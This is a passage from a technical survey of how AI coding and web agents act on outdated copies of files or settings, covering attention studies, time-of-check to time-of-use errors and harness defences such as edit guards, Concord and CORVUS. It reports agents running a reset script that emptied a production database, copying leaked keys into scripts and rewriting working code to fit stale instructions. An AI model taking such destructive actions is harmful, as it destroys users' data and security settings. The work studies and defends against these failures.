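Real models have many layers and heads, and can learn to take the order of updates into account. The formula fits the results for Qwen2.5-7B only roughly. At 40 lines, the model's accuracy with two old values was 85%, which corresponds to a *w* of about 11. That *w* predicts 59% accuracy with eight old values, but the measured accuracy was 45%. Either the current value's advantage shrank as old values accumulated, or some other assumption failed. A model that answers correctly with 256 old values must either increase the current value's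 advantage as old values accumulate or identify the latest value through explicit reasoning.

Rotary encoding, the usual method of encoding position, does not guarantee that the most recent value has an advantage from being closer to the question. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so a score can rise and fall with distance like a wave. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every 10 positions. A current value 1 position back is favoured over an old value 5 positions back by odds of about 6 to 1. If five more positions come between these values and the question, the odds reverse, although the current value is still nearer. Actual models combine many such waves, and a particular head may still favour recent text over the distances that occur in practice.

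### Redirecting attention or repeating the current value

If attention to old values contributes to the errors, shifting attention to the current value should correct some of them. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that finds the current and old values in each dialogue. They then added a number β to the current value's attention scores and subtracted β from those of the old values, in selected heads at the last position of the prompt. This multiplies the ratio of the current value's attention weight to each old value's by exp(2β). In the one-layer formula with eight old values, equal scores and *T* = 1, a β of 1 would raise the current value's probability from 11% to about 48%.

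They compared this method with a plain reminder, an extra message that gives the current value before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 960 test dialogues for the five models in which β adjusted to each prompt.

| Model | Original prompt | Attention redirected | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
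| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |

Redirecting attention greatly improved accuracy in all five models and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already correct. Redirecting it in randomly chosen heads did not help. A simpler version with a fixed β was less reliable. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised accuracy by only about one point, while a reminder raised accuracy from 41% to 99%.

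The reminder worked better in the Qwen and Mistral models, and redirecting attention worked better in the Llama and Gemma models. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong about a third of the time even when the correct value was stated just before the question. A notice telling an agent that a file has changed may therefore not be enough for every model. These are small models, though, and newer ones have far less trouble with explicit updates.

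Redirecting attention is mainly useful as evidence about the cause of the errors, because the program had already identified the right answer. To do that, it relied on prior knowledge of the variables, their possible values and the phrases that the dialogues use for updates. The method also requires access to the model's internal computation, which users of a commercial model normally don't have.

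### Reasoning before acting

An agent also has to act on the current value, and sometimes the context describes a change without stating the result. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studies this with a small simulated file system in which the agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The first message lists which files are locked. From time to time, a background event switches a file's lock, and the agent is told which file changed but not whether it is now locked. All the messages stay in the context, so the agent always has enough information to work out the current state.

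The two models in this study, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, can either reason before each command or give the command directly. Without reasoning, 23% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a log file targeted a locked one, compared with 15% for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning, the rates were about 2% and 4%. Most of this improvement remained when the harness deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn, so it came mainly from working out the current state at the moment of action.

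When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, it tended to give the last lock state explicitly stated in the context, even if a later event had reversed it. Mouseli and Moayedi measured this with AUROC, a score where 1 means the model's answers perfectly separate locked files from unlocked ones, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the answers tend to be reversed. Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the stated lock state was still current and 0.28 when it was outdated. With reasoning, it scored 0.77 on outdated states. Qwen3.5-9B was close to chance on outdated states, with or without reasoning.

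The agent's own notes could make the problem worse. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and a new event then locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when the harness removed the notes and in 31 when it kept them. With reasoning, it still did so in 21 cases when the notes were kept. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event halved these mistakes from 26 to 13, but only when the model reasoned.

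In most of the unsafe commands in the main experiment, however, the model had accurate information and broke the rule anyway. Of the 112 times that Qwen3-8B acted on a locked log file without reasoning, 106 involved a file whose lock had not changed since the context last described it as locked. In a set of saved situations, giving the model a correct table of all the locks just before the command reduced the share of unsafe attempts from 49% to 32%, while letting it reason reduced the share to 6%. With the table, the model still had to connect each file's state to the rule about which files it could move.

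## What happens when an agent acts on a value that has changed

An agent that answers a question from an outdated copy gives wrong information. If it acts on the copy, it can delete the wrong data or switch off a security setting. Programmers call this kind of mistake a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error, in which a program checks that something is true and then acts on it after it has stopped being true.

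### From file names to agents

A classic example is a printing program on Unix that runs with administrator rights but serves ordinary users. When a user asks it to print `report.txt`, the program calls `access` to check that the user may read the file, then calls `open` to read it. If the user replaces `report.txt` with a link to a protected password file between the two calls, `open` follows the link and the program prints the passwords.

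*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual fix. The program opens the file once and uses that open file, instead of its name, for everything that follows, so a later change to the name has no effect.

They also state a condition for the error in agents that use web pages, and it fits shell commands as well. Let *a* be an action, s_c the state when the agent looked, and s_u the state when the action takes effect. Bind(a, s) is whatever the action refers to in state *s*. The error occurs when

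s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

An agent might read a configuration that points to the development database, then run the command "reset the configured database". If the configuration has changed in the meantime to point to the production database, the command erases the production data instead.

In the database example, the agent left open a target that it should have fixed earlier. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and fix a value that it should have looked up later. If the shop's agent writes "free shipping from 100" on a web page, the page will show 100 whatever the configuration file now contains, because the action contains the number itself.

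Data has far more time to change before an agent acts on it than before an ordinary program does, because a model has to run between reading the data and acting. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the click, with a range of 3 to 13 seconds. That delay occurs within a single step, but a coding agent may use a file's contents hours after reading them at the start of a session.

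### Tests of the error and of defences

*Mind the Gap* (2025) is the first study of these errors in agents in general. Lilienthal and Hong took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office environments, and kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the 66 were vulnerable, because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it staying the same. The resulting benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, counts the tasks where such an error is possible. It doesn't measure how often a change does harm.

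Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with GPT-4o. Prompt rewriting rewords the user's request so that the agent checks again just before acting, or acts in one step. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. State monitoring halts the agent when it is about to complete a risky pair of tool calls, using a list of pairs that GPT-4o compiled from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Tool fusing combines the check and the action into one tool call, which removes the model's reasoning step between them. In the messaging environment, this cut the average gap between check and action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

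With all three defences together, the share of executed trajectories (complete runs of a task) with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight trajectories to about five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans. The shorter gap between reading a value and acting on it is the more convincing result, and it came from removing the model's step between the two.

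Jiang and colleagues caused the changes themselves, in tests of ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. On one page, the agent has to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks, then $700 by the time it clicks. All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or a time limit ran out. Three avoided clicking the wrong thing when the layout shifted, because they identify a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. That method doesn't help when the button stays the same but the price changes.

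A system prompt warning about page changes made no measurable difference. Recording changes to the page while the model was thinking, and cancelling the action if there were any, did prevent errors. In the agent that Jiang and colleagues modified, errors occurred in all 14 cases before this change and in none afterwards, with ten runs of each case. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the action. Harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent.

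A check can only detect changes in what it compares. Xu's defence for desktop agents compares screenshots and open windows just before each click. It stopped all 180 attempts to cover the screen or slip another window under the click, but almost none of the attacks that placed an invisible layer over a web page.

### Four unannounced changes in Claude Code

The security company Backslash tested ordinary coding sessions with no attacker. *When Your Coding Agent Acts on a Fact That Changed* (Rapoport, August 2026) reports the results for Claude Code 2.1.247 with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The samples are small, and Backslash has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells security software for coding agents.

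Each run had two steps in one session. In the first, the agent read a configuration file. An edit, a download of new code or a switch to another git branch then changed a value in the file, and the agent got no notice of the change. In the second step, Rapoport asked for a routine job that depended on the value. Claude Code was in auto mode, so software, not a person, decided which commands to allow. Rapoport scored the files the agent wrote and the data that survived, and ignored what the agent said about them.

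| Scenario | Change after the agent's read | Error | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled authentication | `REQUIRE_AUTH` goes from False to True | Writes production settings with authentication off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Retired key | A new key replaces one that leaked | Writes the old key into a deployment script | None (wrote no key) | 12 of 12 |
| Old database host | The database moves to a new address | Writes the old address into the connection code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
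| Production database | The configured database goes from development to production | Runs the reset script on production | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The matched controls were identical except that nothing changed between the steps. No control run wrote a wrong value, so the errors did not come from a general inability to do the jobs. But in a control, the value the agent remembers is still correct, so success doesn't show that the agent would have looked again. The 11 runs in which Opus wrote the new database address are better evidence that it could find the new value. In a separate version of the database scenario, where the request was only to run the reset script, a permission rule blocked both control runs, and Rapoport draws no conclusion from that pair.

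Twelve runs are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. For 10 errors in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 98%. The two models clearly differ on the database host, but the difference between 10 and 5 on the production database could be chance. Rapoport calls the figures a floor because the old value was still fresh in the context. They are at most a floor for sessions in which such a change has happened, since the experiment produced one in every run and did not measure how often they happen in real work.

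The database scenario began with a file named `db.conf` that contained `DB_ENV=dev`. After the agent had read it, a branch switch brought in a version with `DB_ENV=prod`. Rapoport then gave the agent a list of chores for tidying up the development environment, one of which was to clear the test data by running `./reset_db.sh`. The script reads `db.conf` when it runs, so it emptied the production database. (Both databases were text files with a few rows, which made the damage easy to check.)

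The first chore on the list was to note the current git branch. That could have alerted the agent to the switch, but a branch name doesn't show which database the script will clear. In seven runs, Opus read `db.conf` again, saw `prod` and stopped. In its other five, it ran the script, noticed what had happened and restored the data from git, where a real production database would not normally be stored. Sonnet lost the data in ten runs and, in one of them, reported the loss frankly.

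*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives a rough comparison from a different setting, in which some commands stop being valid during the task. Models from three companies used commands that were no longer valid. Sonnet 5 did so 2.33 times per task on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times and Qwen 3.6 27B 3.67 times. These calls should be easier to recover from than Backslash's, because the commands no longer work, whereas `reset_db.sh` did.

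### The guard against overwriting a changed file

In Claude Code, if a file has changed since the agent last read it, the edit tool rejects the agent's write and returns a message to read the file again. According to finisky's blog post *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, the tool compares the file's modification time with the time of the last read. It checks once before asking the user for permission, so that the user isn't asked to approve an outdated edit, and again immediately before writing.

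The guard did not fire in any of the Backslash scenarios. In one, the agent read an authentication setting from `config.py` and wrote the old value into `prod_settings.py` after `config.py` had changed. The guard checks whether the file the agent is writing has changed since the agent last read it, so it missed the change to `config.py`. The agent copied the retired key from `.env` into `deploy.sh` in the same way.

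In the database reset, the agent ran a shell command instead of making an edit. The command's text was the same before and after the branch switch, and only its target had changed. A permission rule that inspects the text `./reset_db.sh` therefore gives the same result in both cases.

Even where the guard applies, the agent has to respond to it sensibly. Altimate-code, a coding tool with a similar guard, refused 984 edits in one week of March 2026, in 11 bursts averaging about 90 each. The agent kept retrying the edit without rereading the file, despite an instruction in the error message to do so. The longest burst had 295 refusals within five minutes. The guard protected the files, but each retry used tokens and a tool call. One proposed fix was for the software to reread the file automatically and give up after three attempts.

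### Keeping the reset away from production

Some remedies change the context, for instance by refreshing old copies automatically or starting a new session after a branch switch. Others change only how the agent acts. Rapoport's database scenario is a useful test for these because the obvious fix for the other three scenarios has no effect on it.

One fix is to write code that looks up the value when it runs. In 8 of its 12 runs with the API key, Sonnet wrote a deployment script that loads the key from `.env`, although the request was for a script with the key written into it. Such a script keeps working when someone replaces the key. In the other four runs, Sonnet asked first and wrote no script. Production settings that import `REQUIRE_AUTH` from `config.py` would also have picked up the change to True, but they would pick up a later change back to False too.

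`reset_db.sh` reached production because it looks up its database at run time. The user wanted to clear the test data whichever branch was checked out, so the command should have named the development database explicitly. A key or a host address should usually follow the current configuration, but the target of a destructive command should stay fixed once someone has chosen it.

Rereading `db.conf` in the turn that runs the reset would have revealed the problem, as it did in Opus's seven careful runs. It still leaves a gap. After the harness returns the file's contents, the model needs several seconds to produce the next command, and if a person has to approve it, the wait can last minutes. The user could switch branches during that time. A single shell command can do both steps without another model call:

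`grep -q '^DB_ENV=dev$' db.conf && ./reset_db.sh`

This line starts the reset only if `db.conf` is set to `dev`. If approval comes before the whole line runs, the wait for approval no longer falls between the check and the reset. A very short gap remains because the script opens `db.conf` again, and the file could change between the two reads. To close that gap, the script would have to read the setting once, compare it with the value the agent expects, and use that same reading to choose the database. This is the same idea as opening the printed file only once.

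Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for browsers. An agent would send each action with a condition, and the browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held. Browsers don't offer this yet, so the researchers' own defence leaves 0.13 seconds uncovered.

Rapoport also recommends showing a command's resolved target before anyone approves the command, so that the user sees "wipes production" instead of just the script's name. A user who had asked for a clean test environment would probably refuse. But the target could change again between the approval and the reset, so the approval has to expire if it does.

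Some existing agent products keep honoring an approval after something it depended on has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examines 17 security advisories in which an agent product did something outside the scope of an approval or policy. In five of them, the approval stayed valid after a change to a script, a configuration entry, a policy, a link or the list of places where the system looks for programs. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, finds the same weakness behind several kinds of security problem, from TOCTOU errors to plugins that stay trusted indefinitely after one approval. Only two of the 39 papers in that survey are specifically about TOCTOU errors.

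A stricter method is to approve the result of an operation. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system for business software in which an approval lists the exact changes an operation may make and lapses if the relevant state changes first. EffectMatch runs the operation inside a database transaction, which holds the changes back until a final commit. If the changes differ from the list, it cancels them all. For the reset, the list would contain the rows of the development database, so a deletion of production rows would not take effect.

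In tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let all the correct operations through and blocked every incorrect commit that Zhang and colleagues tried. It needs a database that can hold changes back, and someone other than the agent has to specify the permitted result. For a payment to an outside service, the system can check the approval beforehand and stop later steps if the result is uncertain, but it can't reverse the payment.

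The last option is to give the agent its own copy of the project, for instance with a git worktree, which lets one repository have several working directories on different branches. The user's branch switch would then not have changed the agent's `db.conf`, and the script would have cleared the development database as intended.

In the host scenario, however, isolation would make things worse. The agent's private copy would still contain the old address after the database had moved, so even a careful reread would confirm the wrong value. Separate directories also don't give agents separate databases, since two copies of the project can hold the same production address. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that live production databases often cannot be copied for each agent.

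For the reset, it is safest to name the development database in the command and have the script verify it just before the reset. Giving the agent its own isolated copy would prevent the accidental branch switch, but would not protect against a wrong setting in that copy.

### Several agents changing the same project

When several agents work on one project, data that an agent has read routinely changes without the agent detecting it. Khan illustrates this with a hypothetical travel booking. One agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends a few seconds drafting a flight reservation. The date changes to 21 June during those seconds, but the agent still books the flight for the 14th.

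To see how often such overlaps occur, Khan ran GPT-4o in six scenarios modelled on public templates for multi-agent systems. Overlaps appeared in 90 of the 100 sessions where agents shared a workspace they could all edit, and in none of the 500 sessions without one. Khan concedes that this contrast largely follows from the definition, since agents can't change shared data that doesn't exist. Giving an agent the current value changed its decision anywhere from never to every time, depending on its role.

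A system called STORM extends the modified-since-read guard to all the files that an agent has read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, give each file *g* a version number and accept a write only if

v_observed(g) = v_current(g) for every file g the agent has read.

In the authentication scenario, suppose the agent had read version 1 of `config.py` and another agent had then saved version 2. STORM would refuse the first agent's write to `prod_settings.py`, even though nobody had changed that file, and report that that agent's copy of `config.py` was out of date. Claude Code's guard misses this case. STORM would not have stopped `reset_db.sh`, because it checks file writes and not the effects of shell commands. As described, it also counts only changes made through its own editor, so it would need to monitor the disk to detect a user's branch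 switch.

On a benchmark of 16 Python projects, teams of agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests with STORM and 63.8% with separate git worktrees. A single agent passed 66.4%. STORM also beat worktrees with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but on this measure a single agent did slightly better than STORM with both models. These results compare whole systems, and STORM's agents also leave notes for each other in the code, so the gain isn't all due to the check.

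Checking whether anything an agent has read has changed, and refusing its action if so, can block many actions needlessly. Agents search entire projects, and most changes to what they have read don't affect their work. Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, therefore notifies the agent of a change and lets the model decide whether it matters. Even a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, misjudged this in only 5% of trials.

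Keeping agents from writing to the same things isn't enough to prevent errors. On a live cluster of servers, one agent had to repair every service running a faulty version, and another had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services to repair before the copy existed. The second read the faulty version just before the repair and copied it. Both agents did what they were asked, but a faulty copy remained.

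The older solutions from databases add overhead. An agent can lock data before reading it, which makes other agents wait. In Khan's tests, locking raised the cost of the worst-affected workload by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alternatively, the system can check for conflicts at the end and make the agent redo its work if there is one. Khan found that this added about one model response per conflict, so the overhead was small when conflicts were rare. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, where conflicts were frequent and each one discarded a whole task, this method used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another, and took longer.

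## Refreshing, marking or removing old copies in the context

Checking a value just before an action can prevent a wrong edit or reset, but the old copy stays in the context and the model receives it again at every later call. The harness can also refresh, mark or remove the old copy. Suppose the shop's agent has read a free-shipping threshold of 100, and someone then changes the threshold in the file to 50. The table lists what the harness could do before the next call, from the weakest measure to the strongest.

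| Measure | What the harness does | Is 50 in the context? | Does the file's old text remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Adds a line with the name of the changed file | Only if the agent rereads the file | Yes |
| Diff | Adds the changed lines, with 100 before and 50 after | Yes | Yes, now in two places |
| Replacement | Changes 100 to 50 in the stored observation | Yes | No |
| Live copy | Keeps file contents out of the history and inserts the current file before each call | Yes | No |

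The stronger measures require more of the harness. To add a notice, it only has to detect that the file changed. A diff also requires the earlier version of the file. To replace the old copy, the harness has to track which part of which file each passage in the context came from. A live copy requires the harness to use a different method of reading files, beginning at the start of the session.

### A test with 40 questions

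Liu and colleagues compared the first three measures, using their own system, Concord, for the replacement. They took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from several documents, and saved the documents as files. In each task, they altered a fact that the answer depends on, such as a name or a date. As soon as the agent had read the altered sentence, the test software restored the original in the file, leaving the error only in the agent's copy. The researchers graded the final answer against the original facts. The agent could search files, read them and submit an answer, but it had no shell.

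In the alert condition, the harness added the path of the changed file to the next tool result. In the diff condition, the agent had a tool that showed the old and new sentences, and the harness refused an answer until the agent had used this tool on the latest version. The table shows the number of correct answers and the total tokens used for all 40 tasks.

| Treatment | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
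|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (590,000 tokens) | 15 (409,000) | 24 (563,000) |
| Alert | 26 (610,000) | 23 (431,000) | 31 (621,000) |
| Diff | 36 (1,079,000) | 31 (663,000) | 38 (903,000) |
| Concord | 40 (503,000) | 40 (390,000) | 40 (525,000) |
| No change to the files | 40 (285,000) | 40 (220,000) | 40 (411,000) |

Diffs corrected most of the errors but used many tokens. Across the three models combined, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than diffs and produced no errors.

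The untreated agents still answered 15 to 24 questions correctly. The models may have already known some of the answers, since HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, and some agents may have reread a file after it was restored.

Concord's perfect scores come from a small test. A score of 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 91%, and the three models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. The test also suits Concord well because each change affected known sentences in local text files. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the result as a guarantee for other kinds of work.

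### When a notice is enough

The runs with GLM 5.2 show why alerts often failed. When the agent read a file after the alert, it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases. When it saw the alert but did not read a file again, it was correct in only 2 of 8. In the other 14 cases, the alert arrived only as the agent was trying to submit its answer, and it was correct in 4.

The agents chose whether to reread, so the 18 questions may have been easier than the others. Another explanation for the difference is that the alert contained only a file name, not the new value, so the right answer was usually missing from the context unless the agent reread the file.

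A harness could require the second read. The diff treatment did something similar by blocking the answer, but this added steps. GLM 5.2 averaged 6.7 steps per question, compared with 3.7 when nothing changed, and it called the diff tool at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks.

A short text can work very well when the agent already has access to the current information and only needs to know which source to follow. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested this with an outdated AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, in projects whose code no longer followed those instructions. Without any added text, 7.5% of Claude Code's choices and 0.8% of Codex's matched the existing code. Adding one sentence raised these shares to 94.4% and 88.3%. Without that sentence, Codex rewrote working code to fit the outdated instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and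 in 17 of those the project's original tests failed.

More information about changes can also mislead an agent. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) had two agents take turns editing the same code and gave some agents the edit history, to test whether knowing who made each change would help them preserve each other's work. Agents removed each other's lines more often when they had the history. The transcripts suggest that they often mistook the other agent's edits for a failed attempt at their own task. A diff has the same weakness because it contains the changed lines but not the reason for the change.

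An agent may also know about a change, read the new code and still handle it badly. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 200 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. When an agent reached the relevant code, the test software made a small edit there on behalf of a simulated user and sent the agent a message about it. The edits looked plausible but conflicted with the task.

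The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points, with drops of 1.3 points for GPT 5.5, 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code remained at the end. The user's edit was wrong in these tests, so an accurate copy of the file would not have been enough. The agent also had to decide whether to keep the edit and then test the result.

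Such edits are extreme, but users do change code while agents work on it. In SWE-chat, a set of real coding sessions, Tan and colleagues found changes attributed to the user in 59% of sessions.

### Change notices in the Zed editor

Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its developers tried several kinds of change notice in 2025, and their pull requests (proposed code changes with explanations) describe the problems they ran into.

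At first, the harness added a message in the user's role to the end of the conversation, listing the files the user had changed. In *Less disruptive changed file notification* (pull request 31693), Syvokon and Bowers report that agents stopped their work to read the changed files or thanked the user. Both reactions make sense because a user's message normally calls for a response.

The two developers labelled the notice as automatic, told the agent not to reply to it, and moved it to just before the agent's last message. This worked, but they noted that it "slightly hurts caching". The harness generated the notice again for each request instead of saving it in the history, so when the notice disappeared, the text after it no longer had the same prefix.

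Syvokon then removed the notices entirely in pull request 32974. They distracted the agent and interfered with caching, and their position in the context caused problems for Claude models that reason before they answer. The plan was to bring the notices back as a tool.

The notifications returned on 7 July 2025, when Syvokon added a tool named `project_notifications` in pull request 34005. The harness ran it automatically before a model call. If there was something to report, the harness inserted the tool request and its result into the history, as if the model had made the request. The tool's description included a note that no immediate action was necessary.

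Syvokon later limited the harness to one notice per change (pull request 34026). Before that, it had repeated a notice until the agent read the file. Syvokon also replaced the list of file names with diffs of the user's edits, so that the agent would not have to reread the files (pull request 34487).

Zed disabled the tool by default "for the time being" on 17 July 2025, ten days after introducing it. The tool was no longer in Zed's *Tools* list in July 2026.

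In November 2025, Zed adopted a check on edits instead. Feldman's *Fix stale edits* (pull request 42895) made the agent's edit fail if the file's modification time differed from the time recorded at the last read. The agent then gets an error message with instructions to read the file again. The edit also fails if the file has unsaved changes in the editor, and the agent has to ask the user to save them. The harness records the new modification time after each successful edit, so the agent's own changes don't block its next edit.

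This check adds nothing to the context until an edit fails, so it avoids the distraction and caching problems that the notices cause. But like Claude Code's guard, it covers only edits to the changed file.

Feldman's code also doesn't check file contents restored from a saved conversation. When a user reopens the conversation, the old contents return to the context, but the list of read times starts out empty. The harness makes the comparison only for files on that list, so it skips the restored files until the agent reads them again.

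Other coding agents have similar checks, including the one described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), but some widely used ones do not. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Only Claude Code's own write tool rejected a write based on an outdated read. In all three agents, a write through the shell overwrote the change made since the read.

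But with real models, the other change survived in 99 of 99 valid runs, because the model reread the file or only appended text to it. In those runs, the change was in the file the agent was about to write. Agents often used the old value in Backslash's tests of Claude Code, where the change was in a different file that they had no immediate reason to open.

### How Concord repairs a copy

Concord sits between the harness and the sources, and works in three steps.

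**Registration.** When a tool result enters the context, Concord gives it an identifier and records its source file, the lines it covers, its place in the context, and a hash of the file's contents, which serves as the file's version. A two-way index lets Concord find the source of any result and all the results that came from a source.

**Detection.** When a file changes, Concord looks up every observation taken from it, including those in the contexts of other agents. An observation stays valid if the change is outside the lines it covers.

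**Reconciliation.** For each stale observation, Concord then applies one of four policies:

- Refresh the copy by reading the source again.
- Annotate it with a warning.
- Suppress it, so that later calls leave it out.
- Force the agent to reread the source before it continues.

A developer can choose a policy for everything, for one type of source or for a single observation. The version that Liu and colleagues tested decides by the size of the change. It treats a change as small if the old and new passages both have *n* tokens and differ in at most

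max(2, ⌊n/5⌋)

of them, or if a similarity score for the two passages is at least 0.78. Concord replaces the text directly when the change is small. When it is larger, Concord leaves the old copy out and adds a notice that makes the agent read the file again.

Suppose the shop's threshold appears in a passage of 20 tokens. Concord allows up to four of them to differ, and only one does, so it would change 100 to 50 in the first observation, o₁. At the third call, the model would receive a context in which the file seems to have always contained 50.

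The rule measures how much text has changed, not how important the change is, so switching an authentication setting from False to True counts as a small edit. The agent gets the right value, but nothing in the context shows that the value was once different. If the agent has already made a plan based on the old setting, it has little reason to revisit that plan.

The tested version detects only writes made through one editing tool, `apply_patch`. It would miss most of the ways files change outside an agent's view, including a developer saving the file in another program, a code formatter, or a branch switch like the one that led Claude Code to reset a production database in Backslash's test.

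Liu and colleagues designed Concord so that developers can add other detectors. For local files, a detector could use operating system notifications or intercept the system calls that write to the disk. For a remote service, it may have to poll (check the current version at intervals), so it could miss a change that someone reverses between two polls.

Concord also has to identify the source of each observation. This is easy when the agent calls a tool to read one file. But if a shell command searches 50 files and prints a combined result, one observation has many sources, and a change to any of them may affect it. Liu and colleagues expect such cases to require more rereading, at a higher cost.

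Removing an old copy can also destroy information. *ReFold* (2026) examined four common ways of trimming an agent's context and found that 17% to 48% of all text returned by tools became unrecoverable. It counted text as recoverable if the trimming method could restore it or the agent could read it again from an unchanged file. A stale copy fails the second condition because its file has changed. If an old value may still matter as a record, the harness should save it outside the context before replacing it.

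### CORVUS and live copies

A harness can avoid storing file copies in the history instead of repairing old ones. *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, a developer's blog post from July 2025, proposed "live context", in which the harness includes the current contents of selected files in every request. A year later, Zheng and colleagues implemented and tested a similar design in CORVUS.

CORVUS replaces the usual tool for reading files with one called `sync_file`. It keeps a list *S* of files that the agent has asked for. At step *t*, the harness does the following:

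1. It reads every file on the list from the disk. The current contents form the synced context Cₜ.
2. It builds the prompt Pₜ = M ⊕ T ⊕ Hₜ₋₁ ⊕ Cₜ, where *M* is the system message, *T* describes the tools, Hₜ₋₁ is the history and ⊕ joins the texts together.
3. It calls the model, which returns its reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ.
4. If the action is `sync_file` for some file, the harness adds the file to the list and stores only a short marker, "sync:" and the path, as the observation oₜ. It carries out any other action as usual and stores the result.
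5. It adds rₜ, aₜ and oₜ to the history.

In the shop example, the first call would put the configuration file on the list. The second call would contain the marker and, at the end of the prompt, the file with a threshold of 100. After the edit, the third call would contain the same marker, but the file at the end would have a threshold of 50. CORVUS reads the file before every call, so it doesn't need to detect the edit. A branch switch or a change in another editor would therefore also appear at the next call, which is a clear advantage over the tested version of Concord.

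Zheng and colleagues compared CORVUS with an otherwise identical agent that stored its file reads in the history. They used 573 programming tasks, 382 from the benchmark SWE-PolyBench Verified and 191 with large code changes from the harder SWE-Bench Pro. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for SWE-PolyBench Verified and the second is for SWE-Bench Pro. The last column covers both benchmarks.

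| Model | Cut in input tokens | Cut in reasoning cycles | Tasks solved, ordinary agent → CORVUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31%, 9% | 18%, 5% | 19.2% → 20.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45%, 18% | 30%, 14% | 25.8% → 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50%, 43% | 37%, 28% | 28.1% → 29.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 28%, 15% | 15%, 5% | 20.1% → 21.1% |

A reasoning cycle is one pass through the loop, with one model call. Some of the savings came from less rereading. In the ordinary agent with Sonnet 4, 26% of file reads repeated an earlier one, and CORVUS reduced repeated reads by 22% to 86% across the models tested. In most cases, the agents also needed fewer steps of other kinds. The final prompt of a task was 15% to 32% shorter.

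The share of tasks solved hardly changed. The largest difference, for Sonnet 4.5, was about eight tasks out of 573 and could be chance. Removing old copies therefore made the agents neither noticeably worse nor noticeably better at programming. Each agent worked alone in these tests, so files changed only through its own actions. Zheng and colleagues expect CORVUS to help when a developer edits the same files as the agent, but they did not test this. Their results support using live copies to save tokens, but give only indirect evidence that live copies prevent errors after someone else edits a file.

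All four models date from 2025. The savings were larger for Sonnet 4.5 than for the two older Claude models, but that doesn't show whether the trend would continue with models from late 2026, which may reread files more or less often.

CORVUS can also be combined with methods that shorten the history after it has grown. With Sonnet 4.5 on the 382 SWE-PolyBench tasks, CORVUS alone used an average of 796,000 input tokens. Summarising the history used 1,036,000 without CORVUS and 644,000 with it. Masking, which hides older tool results, used 1,118,000 without CORVUS and 653,000 with it.

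The effect of the combinations on the quality of the work is less clear. Adding CORVUS to summarising reduced the share of tasks solved from 39.5% to 36.7%, or about 11 fewer tasks. Across the four shortening methods that Zheng and colleagues tried, the effect of adding CORVUS ranged from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 3.9.

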